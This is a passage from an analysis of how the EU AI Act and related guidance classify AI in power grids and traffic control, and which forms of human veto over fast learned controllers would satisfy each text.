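| Analyses traffic flow but does not directly change the signals | No | It provides insights only |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes | No separate reason |
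| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | An operator decides what to do |
| Monitors a grid's networks for cyber threats and alerts staff | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The traffic-light example may be open to dispute because the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the narrower definition became law in July. A company that sells adaptive signals only to reduce delays could argue that they have no safety purpose, especially since a separate conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens. The grid examples are also hard to apply consistently. The list of systems that are not high-risk includes another one that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check.

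The cybersecurity example describes a tool that only alerts staff. The Act's introductory text goes further and excludes any component intended solely for cybersecurity. Software that automatically isolates a pump operator's workstation would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though the isolation could cause a flood. This seems to be a gap in the law, because it classifies the software by purpose even when the physical effects are as serious as a safety system's.

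The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and they were apparently still not final in late November. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, on the blog of the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ended on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered other AI Act developments on 24 November but did not report the guidelines' adoption. The final version will not be binding either.

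The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Orrick notes that systems already on the market by then need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company could therefore buy a learned controller in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet Article 14.

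Companies also have few technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The others were still in development, so no harmonised standard yet specifies what a stop function should do in a system that acts within milliseconds.

### Which veto would satisfy each text

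A person can veto a single action, its continuation, a scheme's armed state, a setting or the deployment of the controller. The table applies these five options to a learned controller that acts in less than a second. None of the texts uses these categories, so the table gives the most plausible reading of each.

| Text | Veto that would satisfy it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's 2024 white paper | A single action | All the others, so the controller would have to stay out of service |
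| CISA and ASD's ACSC | A single action for critical operations; otherwise the armed state and settings, with a conventional fallback | Deployment alone |
| Sharma and Pursiainen | The armed state and settings, if the design is safe | A veto without safeguards in the design |
| Gaube and colleagues | A setting, if people monitor the results and their changes reduce harm | Any veto that does not reduce harm |
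| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | A setting or deployment, if the holder understands the system and it responds to the right reasons | Any veto whose holder does not understand the system |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The armed state, plus continuation where people can reverse the action | A setting or deployment alone |

The 100-millisecond button would satisfy none of these texts in substance, because nobody could use it to give input, reduce harm or bring the system to a safe state. Formally, it is still a veto over a single action, which is the most demanding entry in the table.
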